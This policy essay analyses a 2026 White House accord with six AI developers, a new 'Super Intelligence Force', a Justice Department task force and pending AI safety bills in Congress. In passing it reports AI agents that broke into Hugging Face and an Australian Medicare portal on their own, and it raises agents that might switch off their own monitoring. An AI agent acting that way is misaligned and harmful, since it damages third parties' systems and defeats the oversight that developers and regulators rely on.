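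## The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September 2026, when Congress had passed no law on AI agents that escape their tests. The meeting produced a one-page pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. Five days later Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of a new AI task force. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so the administration may face serious bills in 2027 and have to defend its preference for a pledge.

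### What the six companies promised

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes most of the text, each company agreed to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking into systems;
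- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems get fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of its board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The signatories will also meet to agree on standards and best practices. They accepted that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

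Large American companies already use a similar system for their accounts. Since 2002 the law has required managers of listed companies to assess their financial controls. At the larger ones, an outside auditor checks that assessment and answers to an independent board committee. Unlike the accord, this system also has detailed published standards for auditors, a public board that inspects them, and possible prison terms for executives who knowingly certify false accounts. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and which standards they apply.

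Suppose an auditor finds in March 2027 that engineers at one of the six companies switched off a model's monitoring for a week to finish a test. The auditor tells the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes the problem. The accord does not require anyone to tell the government, the public or a business whose computers the model may have entered. From 2028, Illinois will at least require large developers to publish a summary of their annual audit.

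The accord's promise to stop models from hacking is broader than the state laws because it covers training as well as deployment and applies even if nobody is hurt. It would apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which California's reporting rules probably did not cover.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes him as comparing it to a constitution. A company that breaks its promises faces no punishment under the accord, but the FTC and state attorneys general could still sue it for misleading the public. California's case against OpenAI already relies partly on the company's assurances about careful testing. If a large developer copies its promises under the accord into its California safety framework, the state can also penalise it for breaking them. Company lawyers therefore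 have a reason to keep the promises vague.

On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to have" its board committee meet to review compliance.

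These dates make the accord easier to check, since a reporter can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. They also suggest that the companies will choose and pay their own auditors. The minimum standards are internal, so a company could set an easy standard and pass the audit, much as it can with its safety framework in California.

### What the Super Intelligence Force does

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. He had said he would model it on the Space Force, but that is a branch of the military that Congress created by statute, whereas the new body is a White House task force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members:

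- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* describes the charter, relying on the Wall Street Journal. The Force will review the risks of AI and how the government now learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents. It will then recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Clayton said the Force had 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's proper role, so the report is due about 1 February 2027.

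The review of incident reporting could be the most useful part of this work. In July the FBI heard about the Hugging Face attack from the victim, and no federal law clearly required OpenAI to tell the federal government. Under existing authorities, the Force could publish an emergency number for developers and tell agencies to pass warnings to one another, but requiring developers to call the number would take an act of Congress. As Clayton describes it, the report could recommend such a law, though that would be surprising from a group that reports to a president who opposes one.

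As of early December, the Force does not seem to have published any findings, and its most visible work has been the meeting of 3 December. The White House said afterwards that officials and the companies had also discussed recent AI discoveries related to cryptography and repeated the government's view that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The deadline for the companies' board committees to meet is the day before the Force's report is due, so the report will probably come too early to judge whether the accord works.

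The Justice Department has set up a partner group, the Super Intelligence Task Force. The department created it in a memorandum of 13 October, which it announced on 5 November, and two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead it (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the group will coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as its main contact with Clayton's Force. It will also take over the work of the department's earlier AI task force, which was set up to challenge state AI laws.

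Under the memorandum, federal prosecutors should notify the group, if it asks, before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. This could stop two offices from pursuing the same company with conflicting theories. It could also give political appointees early warning of a case against a company that signed the accord. The memorandum is mostly about foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud, but its reference to corporate actors engaged in "other unlawful conduct" is broad enough to include a developer.

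### The choice of Clayton and Ferguson

Clayton has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). He was a Wall Street lawyer for many years, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan. The Senate confirmed him as intelligence chief in July.

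This experience is relevant because the accord resembles the rules on company accounts that the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces. Clayton therefore knows how audits can fail and what makes executives take them seriously. He is less well prepared to judge technical claims, such as a developer's assurance that its monitoring would catch an agent trying to switch off that monitoring. He needs engineers for that, and CAISI, the government's main civilian group of them, had no permanent leader in November.

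Clayton's other job, as director of national intelligence, may be a bigger problem. He oversees the NSA, the CIA and the other intelligence agencies, which can tell him what Chinese developers are doing and how foreign spies use AI. But those agencies cannot regulate an American company, they classify much of what they learn, and they want the best models for themselves. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with the other risks. Somebody who believes this will be reluctant to recommend anything that delays an American model.

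Ferguson's membership raises a different problem, because the FTC may have to decide whether to sue OpenAI and Anthropic while its chairman sits on a White House body that works with them on a voluntary alternative to regulation. The appointment did not stop the FTC's investigation, as the agency subpoenaed both companies ten days after Trump named him to the Force. But if the FTC later settles on easy terms, outsiders will not know whether the evidence was weak or the White House intervened.

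There are good reasons to include Ferguson. His investigators may soon know more about the summer's incidents than anyone else in government, and the FTC is the federal agency best placed to act if a company lies about its audits. He could reduce the conflict by staying out of the Force's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic until the investigation ends. Michael should probably stay out of its dealings with Anthropic too, since he wrote the memorandum labeling the company a supply-chain risk and was still defending that label in November.

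### The administration's reasons and the replies

Trump's main argument against regulation is that a slowdown would give Chinese companies an advantage. This is a serious concern because the American lead is small. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 was about five months behind a leading American company in one cyber test, so a law that held back every American release for several months could remove most of the lead.

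However, most duties critics propose would not delay a release for long. A company can report a break-in or pay an auditor without stopping its research, and California already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. The administration has also been willing to interrupt American companies itself, as when it restricted two Anthropic models in June.

The second argument is that the government can use existing law to punish people who misuse AI. After the signing Trump said of misused models that "we are going to nab them", and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could help (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He did not mention the FTC. The CIA was a strange choice, because the law that created it denies it police powers. More importantly, the main federal hacking law probably does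 not cover a developer whose agent breaks into a company on its own.

Trump also said that the models are so complex that outsiders have difficulty examining them. On legislation, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was elusive. Details do go out of date quickly, but a statute can set the basic duties and let an agency update the technical standards, as the EU does with its code of practice.

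Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, draws the opposite conclusion from the models' complexity. In the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), she says that models get harder to oversee as they become more powerful, and that their behavior is becoming harder to explain. If she is right, waiting will make oversight more difficult. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

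The best argument for the accord is its speed. If the companies keep to their dates, each will have hired an auditor a year before Illinois starts to require audits, and the auditors will have learned which methods work. That is a good reason to have a pledge now, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start. But it is a weak argument against a later statute, because a company can break a voluntary promise without penalty, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

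### Federal bills before and after the November elections

Several members of Congress tried to pass AI safety bills in September. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But by the day of the accord, wider bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

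Two other senators sought unanimous consent, which lets the Senate move a bill forward at once if no member objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, tried this on 16 September for a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models, but Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Two weeks later, a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Because one objection is enough to block a request, neither outcome shows how many senators would have voted for the bills.

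| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provisions | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (Republican), House | Incident reports, plans for severe risks, independent reviews | Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (Republican), Senate | A kill switch for every advanced model sold in the United States | Stalled since the objection in September |
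| Liability for AI agents | Josh Hawley (Republican), Senate | Developers and users liable for agents they recklessly design or deploy | Announced in late September, but Hawley will lose his subcommittee chair in January |

Kennedy would leave each company in charge of its own kill switch. Paul feared that such an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. A computing threshold like California's would answer Paul's objection about scope. But a kill switch is useful only if somebody knows when to use it, and in July OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents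 had attacked Hugging Face.

Hawley's proposal deals more directly with what happened last summer. It would let prosecutors charge a company that knows its agents are capable of crimes and fails to build reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. This would fill much of the gap in the hacking law, because prosecutors would no longer have to prove that an employee intended the break-in. After the incidents of 2026, no large developer could credibly claim not to know what its agents could do, so most cases would depend on which safeguards a court considered reasonable.

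The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. A June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan's November outline sets a federal minimum and generally lets states enforce laws that are at least as protective (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The new version should appeal to more Democrats, but it gives the industry less reason to support the bill, and Trahan may lose Obernolte's help.

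#### What the new majorities can do

Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome determined opposition, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. At least two Republicans, Kennedy and Hawley, want AI legislation, but they want different bills. A more promising route may be to attach a short incident-reporting duty to a defence or spending bill that Trump needs to sign.

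An exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Many voters may therefore have been thinking about electricity bills rather than rogue agents.

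Democrats also have to decide who writes the legislation. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work on AI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wants a joint panel of both houses. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a new panel because it would take over part of their work. Van Hollen would let the existing committees continue with urgent bills while the new panel prepares broader ones, which seems a reasonable compromise. Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership and lost on 1 December, and Schumer has not said which approach he prefers.

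### Why developers ask for regulation

OpenAI asked Congress in September for binding national rules of the kind it had outlined in a June blueprint. It wants federal law to build on what California, New York and Illinois have already agreed, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Large developers would have to undergo annual independent audits, protect unreleased model weights from theft, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks.

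Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to place outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinate the pace of development across the industry, and cooperate with other countries. Anthropic said it would admit such evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

These requests may be sincere. Amodei has estimated a one in four chance that AI's future goes very badly. A company that believes this has reason to want a law that slows its competitors too. The accord cannot slow them, because companies can ignore it and new competitors do not have to sign it.

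A more ordinary motive is the desire for uniform rules. Matt Schruers, head of a computer industry trade association, wants a consistent standard in all 50 states and says that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC replied on the same panel that Congress could achieve consistency by matching the strongest state protections. A developer that wanted only uniformity should be able to accept Butler's version, so its reaction to a strict national law would help show whether it had other motives.

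Hawley suspects that developers want an advantage. He accuses their executives of seeking an antitrust exemption and a part in writing their own rules, and his answer was "no, no, no". OpenAI's blueprint gives his suspicion some support. It asks for legal certainty so that developers can work together on safety, and it would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not passed a recognised evaluation. An established American company with a team of compliance lawyers could pass such an evaluation more easily than a start-up or a foreign developer.

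The charge is only partly fair. Sharing a warning about an attack does not harm customers, and Congress could allow it while still forbidding competitors to agree on prices. Amodei's proposal is harder to fit within antitrust law, because companies that agree to release models more slowly are also agreeing to compete less. A public authority should set any limit on the pace of releases. The audits would not affect most small companies, since OpenAI would require them only of large frontier developers.

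Safety, uniformity and advantage can all influence the same company. Outsiders cannot measure how much each matters, but Congress can judge the proposals by their details. OpenAI's blueprint calls for liability without "blanket safe harbors", which leaves room for narrower protections from lawsuits. It would also require companies to report incidents "involving deployed models". If that means models released to customers, OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, because the agent responsible was internal. The blueprint came out about two weeks before the break-in, so its wording was not an attempt to excuse what happened. Still, any federal law should cover internal agents too.
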